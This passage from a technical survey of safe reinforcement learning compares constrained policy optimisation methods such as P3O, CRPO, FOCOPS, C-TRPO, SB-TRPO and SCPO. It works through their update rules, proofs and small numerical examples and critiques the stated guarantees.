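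Their theorem states that the barrier lowers the best achievable objective by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints, provided that the optimum is strictly feasible. The proof assumes that a point with zero gradient minimises the Lagrangian, which is true for convex problems but not in general for neural networks. The problem from the first section, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, is a counterexample. With t = 20, the barrier solution has cos x ≈ 0.926, which is 0.060 above the true optimum and exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.05.

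Even a correct version would apply only to the optimum, not to the policies produced during training. A gradient step of finite length can cross the barrier, although an exact optimiser that started inside the limit never would.

The parameter t is easier to tune than a multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Raising t increases both reward and cost and slows convergence. Liu and colleagues suggest finding a value by binary search, though each trial takes a training run. Over ten seeds on three tasks, IPO earned more reward at lower cost than CPO, but CPO converged faster. The evidence that IPO outperforms primal-dual optimisation is weaker. After a grid search, primal-dual optimisation matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather, and Liu and colleagues attribute its poor result on Point-Circle to bad initial settings.

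### P3O: a penalty only on the excess

A policy that starts over the limit is no obstacle for Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), the method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. P3O minimises

L_R + κ·max(0, L_C)

L_R is PPO's clipped reward objective with its sign reversed. L_C is the clipped cost surrogate plus (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d), so it is positive when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. When the predicted cost is below the limit, P3O is ordinary PPO. P3O therefore penalizes only the cost above the limit, while a fixed penalty like the one described in the first section penalizes all cost.

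This makes an exact penalty possible, meaning that a finite κ can give the same solution as the constraint. For this, Zhang and colleagues require κ to be at least the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. In the two-weight example from the CPO section, with c = −0.06, the multiplier is about 0.35, so any larger κ gives CPO's step inside the same trust region. With κ = 0.2, the best step is about (0.197, −0.036), which leaves the policy 0.03 over the limit.

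The required κ changes during training. In the same example, the multiplier is 1.06 at c = 0.10 and 3.03 at c = 0.19, so κ = 1 would be enough in the earlier case but not in these two.

Zhang and colleagues' proof also relies on the constrained solution minimising the Lagrangian, so it has the same weakness as IPO's. In the cosine problem, the multiplier at the solution x = π/6 is 0.58, so by the proof κ = 1 should be enough. But with κ = 1 the penalised objective, cos x + max(0, sin x − 0.5), is lowest at x = π/2, where sin x is double the limit. Any κ above 1.73 gives π/6. Penalising only the cost above the limit is still an improvement on penalising all of it, since no coefficient on the whole cost works for this problem.

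Another problem with a very high κ is that it multiplies errors in the cost estimate along with the cost. P3O, like CPO, estimates the new policy's cost on the old policy's states, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to κm√δ, where δ is the average KL divergence. They suggest either raising κ during each update up to a maximum or normalising the advantages so that one fixed value suits many tasks. They report stable results over a wide range of κ.

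Over five seeds on Ant-Circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O's average cost was 46 and CPO's was 58. P3O also earned about 18 per cent more reward. On Point-Gather, P3O's average cost was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5, so "hard constraint satisfaction" overstates the result. In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards and pillars, P3O started above the hazard limit but met both limits by the end of training.

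These results are for trained policies. The paper's guarantee that every update improves the policy and satisfies the constraints assumes access to the states the new policy visits, and P3O does not have that access.

Later methods keep P3O's penalty and still require a choice of κ. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a walking robot with normalised P3O and gives each constraint its own tunable κ. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) approximates a method that builds a barrier into the trust region. Its objective reduces to P3O's when the policy exceeds the limit, and it changes the penalty coefficient on a linear schedule.

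### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), which takes a step to raise reward if every estimated cost is at most d + η, where η is a tolerance. Otherwise, it picks one violated constraint and takes a step to lower that cost. CRPO uses neither a multiplier nor a penalty.

With TRPO as the optimiser, CRPO switches between TRPO steps and CPO's recovery steps. In the two-weight example with no tolerance, it takes the step (0.2, 0) when c = −0.06, which leaves the policy 0.06 over the limit. When c = 0.10, it takes the step (−0.12, −0.16) and loses 0.12 of reward, whereas CPO could return to the limit and gain 0.079.

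Over many updates, the share of cost steps acts like a multiplier. If a reward step adds 10 to the cost and a cost step removes 20, about a third of the steps will be cost steps. CRPO switches as soon as the cost estimate crosses d + η, so no accumulated penalty delays the return to reward steps. The cost still oscillates around the limit by an amount that depends on the step size.

Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO approaches the best feasible policy from any starting point. For finite states and actions, with a separate weight for each pair and natural policy gradient steps, the shortfall in return and the excess cost after T updates are both at most proportional to

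√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 · √T)

For 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, this is 20,000/√T, ignoring the unknown constant. Reducing it to 1 would take 400 million updates, each requiring its own long round of value estimation.

A second theorem covers a two-layer neural network in which only the first layer is trained. It assumes that very wide networks of this kind can represent the value functions, that the state features do not concentrate too heavily in any region, and that the estimation noise is well behaved. The bound includes an error that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide. The excess cost again falls as 1/√T, compared with 1/T^¼ in the primal-dual analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, so halving that part of the bound takes 4 times as many updates instead of 16.

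CRPO's guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those at which the algorithm took a reward step. These policies had estimated costs of at most d + η, so the limit on their excess cost follows almost directly from the selection rule. Proving that they also earn enough reward is harder. The theorem excludes every policy that triggered a cost step, so it does not guarantee safety during training, and it does not cover the last policy.

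The experiments used two small control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, each with two constraints and ten seeds. CRPO's costs followed the limits almost exactly and fell below them sooner than those of primal-dual optimisation, even though Xu and colleagues used the best multiplier learning rate they found for that method. CRPO's tolerance η was 0.5 on both tasks, but a wide range of values worked about equally well. Users have to tune only η and the underlying optimiser's settings.

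## First-order updates and trust regions shaped by the constraint

Lagrangian, barrier and switching methods avoid the matrix H by dropping CPO's constrained step. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) and CUP keep a constrained problem in every update but solve it with ordinary gradient steps. Three newer methods change this problem. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region near the cost limit, CSPO strengthens the penalty once the policy has crossed the limit, and SB-TRPO changes how much cost each step must remove.

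### FOCOPS: a target policy, then a network fitted to it

CPO searches over network weights, where it can only solve an approximate problem. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, begin by ignoring the network and searching over every possible assignment of action probabilities to states. In that larger space the surrogate return and cost are linear and the trust region is convex, so the best policy has a simple form:

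π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp((A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a))/λ) / Z(s)

Here ν is the multiplier on cost, λ is the multiplier on the trust region, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot at the edge of a hazard zone is equally likely to drive in or go round. Driving in has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +5, and going round has −1 and −5. With λ = 10 and ν = 0, the probability of driving in under the target policy is 55 per cent. At ν = 0.2 the reward and weighted cost advantages cancel, so the probability stays at 50 per cent, and at ν = 0.3 it falls to 47.5 per cent.

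A neural network usually cannot represent π* exactly, so the second stage moves the weights to bring the network close to it, measured by D_KL(π_θ‖π*) averaged over the batch. Z(s) does not depend on the weights, so up to a constant this loss is

E[D_KL(π_θ‖π_k)] − (1/λ) · E[A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a)], with a from π_θ

FOCOPS minimises this loss by minibatch gradient descent, which needs no matrix H, conjugate gradient or linearised cost. For small steps, the minimum is (1/λ)·H⁻¹(g − νb), which is the step CPO solves for directly, up to the scale of ν.

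The two algorithms differ in how they choose λ and ν. The exact values solve a dual problem that contains Z(s), and for continuous controls Z(s) is an integral over all actions. FOCOPS therefore fixes λ in advance and adjusts ν after each batch by the Lagrangian rule, adding a multiple of J_C − d and keeping the result between 0 and ν_max.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross derive this rule from the slope of the dual problem, which contains the average cost advantage of the target policy. They set that term to zero because the target is close to the current policy. But the term measures the cost that the update will add, and CPO uses it to stop at the limit. In the two-weight example with c = −0.06, the current policy is within its limit, so ν stays at zero if it starts there. With λ = 5, FOCOPS then moves toward the TRPO step (0.2, 0), which ends 0.06 over the limit. CPO sets ν to about 0.35 and stops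 at the limit. In practice, FOCOPS is close to a Lagrangian method with a penalty on divergence, and its multiplier can lag in the same way.

A fixed λ also lets the target policy lie outside the trust region. FOCOPS stops its gradient steps once the average divergence exceeds δ, and it excludes from the gradient any sampled state whose own divergence exceeds δ. Averaged trust regions allow sharp policy changes in rarely visited states, which the second rule partly prevents. An excluded state's divergence can still grow, because gradients from other states change the same weights.

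The settings needed little tuning on the six speed-limited running tasks that Zhang, Vuong and Ross used. Performance was 7.4 per cent lower on average with values of λ other than the best one, 1.5, and only 0.3 per cent lower without the cap on ν.

FOCOPS's guarantee is CPO's worst-case bound on cost, applied to π*. It requires a feasible current policy, exact advantages and the exact λ and ν. The bound does not cover the policy that runs next, which is the network's approximation to a target with a fixed λ and an estimated ν. If the current policy is over the limit, the proof of the closed-form solution no longer holds either. FOCOPS has no recovery step from there and relies on ν rising to bring the cost down. This worked in Swimmer and Ant-Circle, the two tasks where the untrained policy exceeded the limit, but it could take any number of updates.

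### CUP: a projection by gradient descent

CUP has the same two stages as PCPO, improvement and then projection. Yang and colleagues write both with generalised advantage estimates (GAE) and include the penalties from their performance bound:

π_{k+½}: maximise E[A^GAE(s,a)] − α√D̄

π_{k+1}: minimise D(π, π_{k+½}) subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C^GAE(s,a)]/(1−γ̃) + β√D̄ ≤ d

The adjusted discount is γ̃ = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ), where λ is now the GAE parameter. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1−γ̃) is about 6, compared with 100 in CPO's constraint. The factor can be smaller because each GAE advantage already adds up prediction errors over many future steps, with weights that sum to about 17.

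The improvement stage has no trust region, and its penalty is a poor substitute for one. In the two-weight example, the best step is zero for any α above 1.41, as in CPO's penalised update. For any smaller α, the linear model doesn't limit the step, so its actual length depends on the curvature of the surrogate and the number of gradient steps.

For the projection, CUP attaches a multiplier ν to the constraint and alternates gradient steps on the weights and on ν. PCPO's linearised projection instead removes the whole predicted violation in a single step, however large. CUP can recalculate the surrogate as the weights change, so it accounts for the cost's curvature and doesn't need H, but its projection may stop before it reaches the constraint boundary.

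CUP also reacts later than PCPO. It updates ν by adding a multiple of J_C(π_k) − d, the violation of the policy that gathered the data, whereas PCPO uses the violation predicted after the improvement step. With c = −0.06, the TRPO step would end 0.06 over the limit, and PCPO corrects it. If CUP's ν starts at zero, it stays there, and the projection does nothing until a later batch records the violation. In Yang and colleagues' training plots, ν likewise stays flat while the estimated cost is below the limit and becomes active once the cost exceeds it.

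Their safety theorem bounds the excess cost by an amount proportional to β, but a larger β makes the constraint stricter, so the bound should shrink as β grows. At β = 0 the theorem would rule out any violation, although the constraint is then only a surrogate condition like CPO's. The corridor from the section on bounds is a counterexample at λ = 0. The policy that turns into the side room has a surrogate cost change of zero, so with a limit of 1 the projection accepts it, but its true cost return is about 9. The theorem's bound on the return has the same flaw, because it implies steady improvement as α goes to zero, when nothing limits the step. The performance bound does support the older result that a large enough β prevents violations but makes the steps tiny.

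A large β causes a different problem when the policy starts over the limit. Moving away from the current policy lowers the surrogate cost but raises β√D̄. In the two-weight example, once β exceeds 1.41, the penalty rises faster than the cost can fall, so no small step satisfies the constraint. The practical algorithm still runs, because ν keeps growing. On the Humanoid-Circle task, CUP returned to the limit faster than the methods Yang and colleagues compared it with.

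### C-TRPO: a trust region that narrows near the limit

FOCOPS and CUP take little notice of the limit until the measured cost crosses it, and CPO changes its step only when the limit cuts through the trust region. Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), from Milosevic and colleagues, makes the limit part of the distance between policies. Let m = d − J_C(π_k) be the current margin and u the predicted rise in cost. The update is

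maximise E[A(s,a)] subject to D̄ + β[φ(m−u) − φ(m) + φ′(m)u] ≤ δ

The function φ is convex and becomes infinitely steep at zero. The term in brackets is the gap, at the new margin, between φ and its tangent at the old margin. With φ(x) = x log x, which the experiments use, this term equals u − (m−u)·log(m/(m−u)). For a margin m of 0.06, a predicted rise u of 0.01 adds 0.0009 to the divergence, a rise of 0.03 adds 0.009, and a rise all the way to the limit adds 0.06. C-TRPO sets the divergence to infinity for any predicted cost above the limit.

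For the calculation, C-TRPO approximates the new divergence by a quadratic, as TRPO does. This replaces H with H + (β/m)·bbᵀ, where b is the cost gradient. The rest is an ordinary TRPO step with a line search, so C-TRPO does not have to find where a flat cost boundary meets the trust region. (The printed formula for the step takes the gradient of the cost advantage. The update needs the reward advantage, and anyone who copied the formula would train the agent to raise its cost.)

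The two-weight example shows what β does at c = −0.06, where the margin is 0.06:

| β | Step before the line search | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0) | +0.200 | +0.060 |
| 0.01 | (0.195, −0.014) | +0.195 | +0.046 |
| 0.1 | (0.176, −0.068) | +0.176 | −0.009 |
| 1 | (0.163, −0.111) | +0.163 | −0.052 |
| Very large | (0.16, −0.12) | +0.160 | −0.060 |

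As β grows, the step turns until it runs parallel to the cost boundary. With β = 1, the value that Milosevic and colleagues recommend, C-TRPO's step gains 14 per cent less reward than CPO's but keeps most of the margin. C-TRPO reduces the gain even when every step in the trust region satisfies the constraint. At c = −0.25, for example, β = 1 lowers the gain from 0.200 to 0.169.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that the update approaches CPO's as β goes to zero, but this holds only for the exact problem, not for the quadratic version that the program solves. In the first row of the table, the quadratic version gives the plain TRPO step. The line search can only shorten that step, to (0.1, 0) at best, which gains 0.1, while CPO gains 0.189 by moving along the boundary.

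The quadratic is also symmetric, so it penalizes lowering the cost as much as raising it, and very close to the limit its region can extend past the limit. In the example with β = 1, this happens when the margin is below about 0.04. The line search then has to reject steps that exceed the limit, using the same noisy cost estimates. A logarithmic barrier, φ(x) = −log x, would keep the example's quadratic region within the limit at any margin, but Milosevic and colleagues chose x log x because it performed better.

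### What C-TRPO guarantees

Every C-TRPO policy would be safe if the method started from a safe policy, used exact costs and solved each update exactly. The practical update uses only surrogate costs, and its guarantee is close to CPO's. The worst-case slack depends on √δ(β) instead of √δ, where δ(β) is δ minus the barrier term. In the example with β = 1, the barrier term is about 0.0006 and δ is 0.02, which lowers the slack by 1.5 per cent.

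The update chooses a different policy for each β, so the slack need not disappear as β grows, contrary to what Milosevic and colleagues argue. It would disappear if the new policy stayed the same. In the last row of the table, the step runs parallel to the boundary, so the barrier term is almost zero, all of δ is again available for changing behaviour, and the slack returns to CPO's value.

In the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients, policies that start safe stay safe under C-TRPO, and the return converges to that of the best safe policy. C-TRPO's barrier affects only the path training takes to this optimum, whereas IPO's barrier shifts the optimum itself because it is part of the objective. If several safe policies tie for the best return, training ends at the one closest to the starting policy under C-TRPO's divergence. The proofs assume finite states and actions and a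 parametrisation that can represent every policy, which a network with a few thousand weights cannot do for a robot.

When the policy is over the limit, the margin is negative and the barrier is undefined. C-TRPO then switches to cost-only TRPO steps, like CPO's recovery. If it switched back at the limit, the tiny margin would keep the policy there, so it continues recovery until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit. The experiments used 0.8, so with a limit of 25, recovery continues until the cost falls to 20. Milosevic and colleagues report that the reshaped trust region and the longer recovery each reduced violations. C-TRPO's advantage over CPO therefore comes from both, and CPO could adopt the longer recovery without reshaping its trust region.

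*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, mentioned in the previous section, is a first-order approximation to this kind of trust region.

### CSPO: a correction scaled by steepness

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) corrects the policy after it has crossed the cost limit, unlike C-TRPO, which acts before the policy reaches it. CSPO is designed to make up for the lag of Lagrangian multipliers, and its correction depends on how sharply the cost changes with the policy's weights.

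*CSPO* starts from the smallest change in the weights that would remove a violation c, according to a linear model of the cost:

x = −(c/‖b‖²)·b

CPO's counterpart is −(c/s)·H⁻¹b, which makes the smallest change in behaviour. CSPO instead measures the change in weights because this does not require H. It therefore shares the weakness of PCPO's L2 projection. The paper leaves a version based on the Fisher matrix to future work.

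Removing the whole violation at once would be risky with noisy gradients, so CSPO aims for a fraction α. It does not apply the step directly. Instead, it adds a term to the objective that PPO-style updates then minimise:

(α/2) · max(0, predicted violation)² / ‖b‖²

At the current weights, the gradient of this term is αc/‖b‖² times b, which produces the extra multiplier described in the previous section. The program calculates ‖b‖² once per batch and holds it fixed during the gradient steps. The learning rate scales every step, so α is not the fraction of the violation removed per update. With plain gradient descent, a linear cost, a learning rate of 0.01 and α = 0.85, the extra term on its own would remove 57 per cent of the violation in 100 steps.

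The term and its gradient are both zero when the policy is within the limit, so the modified problem has the same KKT points (policies that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum) as the original. P3O needs a large enough coefficient for a comparable result. CSPO does not, because it keeps the ordinary multiplier λ to enforce the limit in the long run. The proof assumes smooth objectives, but PPO's clipping introduces kinks. Under further assumptions, including a capped multiplier, the paper proves that CSPO reaches an approximate KKT point with error ε in on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, so halving ε may take 64 times as many updates.

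A sufficiently small gradient step reduces any violation larger than roughly G_R·G_C/α, where G_R and G_C are upper limits on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. In the two-weight example both lengths are 1, so with α = 0.3 the result covers only violations above 3.3, and the largest violation in that example was 0.25. This threshold is for the worst case, in which the reward gradient points directly towards higher cost, and it ignores any correction from λ. But reward scale does matter, because if all rewards are ten times larger, the same correction is ten times weaker relative to the reward gradient.

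CSPO does not need a feasible starting policy or a recovery phase. The extra term is active from the first update and reward stays in the objective, although the theory assumes that some policy lies strictly within the limit. Users must choose α, which was 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation in the paper's main experiments. The paper also gives an automatic rule that sets α to the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2.

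The measured recovery times give scaling by steepness mixed support. On the simulated humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 epochs to return to the cost limit where the cost gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large. The ant and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, showed the same pattern. *CSPO* presents the slower return as deliberate caution that avoids overshooting and preserves reward. But it also means that violations last longer where the cost is more sensitive to the weights.

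### SB-TRPO: only part of each step for safety

A cost limit of zero breaks several of these mechanisms. Costs are never negative, so a Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall, and C-TRPO never has a positive margin for its barrier. CPO and C-TRPO can spend a long time in recovery. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a small example that recovery can permanently destroy the reward.

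In a wheeled-robot version of their example, the robot first chooses whether to enter a passage, then, once inside, chooses between the goal and a hazard. The best policy always enters and always turns toward the goal. An untrained robot that sometimes turns toward the hazard can lower its cost by turning correctly more often or by entering less often. Cost-only steps never make it enter more often, so if it enters half the time at the start, its return never exceeds half the optimum.

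Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) asks for less safety per update. Let c* be the lowest cost return of any policy in the trust region. The ideal update is

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β(J_C(π_k) − c*) and D̄ ≤ δ

The safety bias β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the achievable cost reduction that each update must make. At β = 1, the rule reproduces both phases of CPO with a cost limit of zero. A smaller β leaves room in the trust region to improve reward, so the robot can learn to turn correctly without also learning to stay out of the passage. The update always has a solution, because the policy with the lowest cost in the trust region, c*, satisfies both the trust-region and cost-reduction conditions.

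For finite states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update drives the cost to its lowest possible value from any starting policy. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the best available at that cost. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also assumes that each update finds the true optimum, using the true return and cost of untried policies.

The practical algorithm computes two steps, a TRPO step for reward and a cost-only step of the kind CPO uses in recovery. It then takes a weighted average of the two, giving the cost step just enough weight to reach the required reduction in the linear model. The average of two steps inside the trust region is also inside it. But the average is not the best step available, as the two-weight example shows:

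| β | Required cut in cost | Change in reward, averaged step | Change in reward, best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | +0.099 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.040 | +0.056 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.070 | +0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.100 | −0.038 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.120 | −0.120 |

At β = 0.75, the setting in the main experiments, the averaged step loses reward while the best step gains some. The averaged step has length 0.152, although the trust region allows 0.2. Wagner and colleagues avoid the exact solution because they consider it numerically fragile when H is large or badly conditioned. But both of their steps already use H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, so the exact solution would need only a few more dot products.

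If the gradients are exact, a sufficiently short move along the averaged step is guaranteed to lower the cost. It is also guaranteed not to lower the return, provided that the cost-only step would not lower it. In the example, the cost-only step loses 0.12 of reward, so only the cost guarantee applies. The line search is looser than the ideal rule because it accepts any step that does not raise the surrogate cost, even if the reduction falls short of the required share.

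The measured update directions suggest that SB-TRPO avoids getting stuck in permanent recovery. On the Car-Circle task, most of its updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to the reward gradient, so they raised the predicted reward, while most of CPO's and C-TRPO's were at 90 degrees or more. Over the tested range of β, from 0.6 to 0.9, higher values gave more safe episodes and less reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear.

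In their main version, Wagner and colleagues also drop the critics and estimate advantages directly from the rewards and costs that followed each action, which cut computation by more than a factor of ten. With critics and generalised advantage estimation, β = 0.8 gave about the same balance of safety and reward as β = 0.75 without them.

SB-TRPO treats all policies with a positive cost the same way, so it needs no special rule for an infeasible starting policy. For the same reason, it does not directly support a positive cost limit. It is also not designed to keep policies safe early in training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm. They recommend additional safeguards for the trained policy because no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

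## State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO)

The methods described so far limit the total cost of an episode, whereas SCPO limits the highest cost at any single step. Zhao and colleagues rewrite that highest cost as a sum of increments, which lets them reuse CPO's solver and adapt its theory.

### One constraint for every step

In a state-wise constrained Markov decision process, as the SCPO paper writes it, the expected cost at every step must be at most w:

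E[C_t] ≤ w for t = 0, 1, …, H

Episodes in the SCPO experiments last up to 1,000 steps, so this problem can have 1,000 constraints, while CPO has one. Zhao and colleagues call it intractable for conventional methods. In their appendix, they simplify it by treating the return and the costs as linear functions of the policy's weights. Even with this simplification, the fastest known algorithm takes time that grows roughly as (n + H)^2.37, where n is the number of weights.

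Adding constraints lengthens the calculation less than it might seem, because n is usually much larger than H. The policy network for the paper's simplest robot has about 9,500 weights, so adding 1,000 constraints would lengthen the calculation by only about a quarter.

CPO's own procedure would face bigger obstacles. It solves a large linear system for each constraint's gradient, so every update would require solving 1,000 such systems. It would also have very little data for each constraint. A batch of 30,000 steps may hold only 30 full-length episodes, each giving one measurement of the cost at, say, step 417. If the robot enters a hazard zone at that step once in 1,000 episodes, 97 per cent of such batches contain no example of it.

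### Turning a maximum into a sum

SCPO replaces all these constraints with one, on the highest cost of the episode. A maximum is awkward for reinforcement learning, because value functions and advantages are built for sums. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep a running record M of the highest cost so far and charge the robot only when it sets a new high:

D = max(C − M, 0)

After each step, M rises by D. On the first step, D is simply the cost. For an episode with costs of 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the record develops as follows:

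| Step | Cost C | M before the step | Increment D | M after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The increments add up to 0.5, which is the peak.

The increment depends on M, the highest cost so far. A cost of 0.3 adds 0.1 if M is 0.2, and nothing if M is 0.5. In a Markov decision process, costs may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, so Zhao and colleagues add M to the state, writing ŝ = (s, M). The result is called the Maximum Markov decision process. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own M and its own limit.

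The expected peak of a policy is then an ordinary expected sum:

J_D(π) = E[D₀ + D₁ + … + D_H]

This sum has no discount factor, because discounting would give late violations too little weight. With γ = 0.99, if a robot first entered a hazard zone at step 500, that violation would count for less than 1 per cent of its full cost. The reward is still discounted. CPO's theory assumes discounted costs over an infinite horizon, so Zhao and colleagues had to prove a version of it for finite episodes without a discount.

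Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, also uses the highest future cost, but it computes this maximum directly instead of as a sum. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that both approaches give the same value at the start of an episode. They prefer the sum because existing tools can bound how much it changes between policies.

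Because SCPO counts only increases in the maximum cost so far, once the robot has incurred a cost of 0.5, it can incur 0.5 again on every remaining step without raising J_D. Similarly, if each collision with a pillar has a cost of 1, collisions after the first don't raise J_D. SCPO's constraint therefore suits harms for which the worst moment matters, while a cumulative constraint better describes damage that accumulates, such as tyre wear.

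### What a limit on the expected peak requires

SCPO requires J_D(π) ≤ w, where J_D(π) is the expected peak cost of an episode. The paper presents this as a rewriting of the state-wise problem, but the new constraint is stricter. An episode's peak cost is at least as high as its cost at any step, so the expected peak is at least as high as the expected cost at any step. A policy that satisfies SCPO's constraint therefore satisfies all the separate per-step constraints.

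Keeping the expected cost at each step within a limit does not keep the expected peak cost within it. Suppose the robot crosses the floor in ten steps and touches a hazard zone on exactly one of them, with each step equally likely, and that touching the zone has a cost of 1. The expected cost at each step is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1. But the peak cost in every episode is 1, so the expected peak is ten times the limit.

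When each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, the peak cost is 1 if the episode contains any violation and 0 otherwise. J_D is then the probability that an episode contains at least one violation, and a limit of 0.05 allows violations in at most one episode in 20. This is the case for the pillars in the SCPO experiments, where contact has a cost of 1. For the hazard zones, the cost is the robot's depth inside the zone, so J_D is the average maximum depth per episode. Limiting that average still limits how often the robot goes deep into a zone. If the expected peak is at most 0.01, at most 10 per cent of episodes can reach a depth of 0.1, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01.

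The constraint does not otherwise limit the spread of peaks around their average, and Zhao, Li and colleagues designed the follow-up to do so.

### The update and its bound

Let N = H + 1 be the number of steps in an episode, and let S[f] be the expected sum of a quantity f over the states of an episode run by the current policy. SCPO's update is

maximise E[A(ŝ,a)] subject to

S[D_KL] ≤ δ and J_D(π_k) + S[A_D(ŝ,a)] + 2Nε_D·√(δ/2) ≤ w

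Actions come from the new policy π. A_D is the advantage for cost increments under the current policy, and ε_D is the largest absolute value, over all states, of A_D averaged over the new policy's actions. The paper writes S as an expectation, but the weights in S add up to N, not 1, so CPO's factor 1/(1−γ) does not appear.

The last term before w is a safety margin for the change in the states visited. CPO's trust-region update has no such term, as the restatement by Zhao and colleagues in GUARD shows, and its guarantee therefore lets the cost exceed the limit by a stated slack. SCPO moves the slack into the constraint, so its guarantee has none. The slack comes from Theorem 1 of the SCPO paper:

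J_D(π′) − J_D(π) ≤ S[A_D(ŝ,a)] + 2Nε_D·S[D_TV(ŝ)]

The proof of the inequality follows CPO's matrix argument with a finite number of steps. Zhao and colleagues first prove it for a discounted sum of increments, then let the discount factor approach 1. Both sides are continuous in the discount factor, so the inequality still holds at 1.

The proof also assumes that nothing follows the last step, so the value function must be zero there. A value function that depends only on the state can meet this condition only if the state includes the time remaining. The sensor readings listed for the experiments do not include a clock, yet a robot with three steps left has much less time to reach a new peak than one in the same place with 900 left. Adding the time remaining to the state would fix this problem.

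Two guarantees follow in the paper. Proposition 1 concerns safety and Proposition 2 concerns reward, with ε the largest average reward advantage in absolute value:

J_D(π_{k+1}) ≤ w

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)

The corridor example from the section on bounds shows how loose Theorem 1 can be. The new policy turns into the side room with probability 0.001 per step, and its actions there have a cost of 1. Over a 100-step episode, the probability of incurring this cost is about 0.09, so the expected peak cost rises from 0 to about 0.09. The surrogate change is zero, ε_D is 1 and S[D_TV] is 0.1, so the theorem allows a rise of up to 20.

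For cumulative costs, CPO's bound was within about a factor of two in the same corridor. Theorem 1 is much looser because the peak can rise to 1 only once per episode, while the theorem allows every later step to add ε_D again. The range of the peak gives a simpler bound. If no step costs more than C_max, the expected peak can rise by at most C_max times the probability that two matched copies of the robot, one under each policy, ever choose different actions. That probability is at most S[D_TV], so the rise here is at most 0.1. This bound is far tighter, but it only limits how much the peak can rise, so showing that an update lowers the peak still requires the surrogate.

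### The practical algorithm

Each iteration follows CPO's and uses the same dual solver. The cost advantage is estimated from D + V_D(ŝ′) − V_D(ŝ), where V_D is a value function for future increments. The violation is now

c = J_D(π_k) + 2Nε_D·√(δ/2) − w

The cost gradient b has to describe the effect on the whole episode. In the pseudocode, b is the gradient of an expectation over sampled states. Implementing this expectation as a per-step average would understate the predicted change in the peak by a factor of up to 1,000.

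When no step in the trust region can meet the linearised constraint, SCPO takes CPO's recovery step. A line search then tries up to 100 step sizes, each 0.8 times the one before, and checks that the divergence stays within δ. It also requires

change in surrogate cost ≤ max(−c, 0)

Under SCPO's relaxed test, the cost may rise by up to the remaining margin if the policy is below its limit. If the policy is above the limit, the cost only has to stay the same or fall, even if most of the violation remains. In the two-weight example, half of CPO's step at c = 0.10 leaves the policy 0.05 over its limit. A strict test would reject that half step, but the relaxed test accepts it because the cost still falls.

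The search also requires that the surrogate reward not fall unless the update problem is infeasible. As printed, this condition can prevent recovery. At c = 0.19 in the same example, a step that returns to the limit exists, but it lowers the reward by 0.064. Every fraction of that step also lowers the reward, so the search rejects all of them and the policy stays over its limit. In the example, this happens whenever c is between 0.16 and 0.2. Above 0.2, the problem is infeasible, so the condition no longer applies and the policy can recover.

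The changes add little computation. On one navigation task with eight hazards, Zhao and colleagues found that SCPO took nearly the same time and GPU memory as CPO and used the processor slightly more.

### Value targets that are mostly zero

The value function V_D predicts how much higher the peak will go in the rest of the episode. In the five-step example above, its training targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The targets fall in steps and stay at zero once the highest cost has occurred. If the highest cost comes at the 100th step of a 1,000-step episode, 900 of the targets are zero. In an episode without any cost, all of them are zero.

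A network fitted to such data can achieve low error by predicting values near zero for every state. If the peak in this episode is 0.5, the average target is only 0.05, and a network that cannot yet tell dangerous states from safe ones will predict about 0.05 for both. The cost gradient depends on the difference between those states, so it would provide little useful information for the policy update. This problem is less severe for critics of cumulative cost, since their targets reach zero only after the last cost of an episode.

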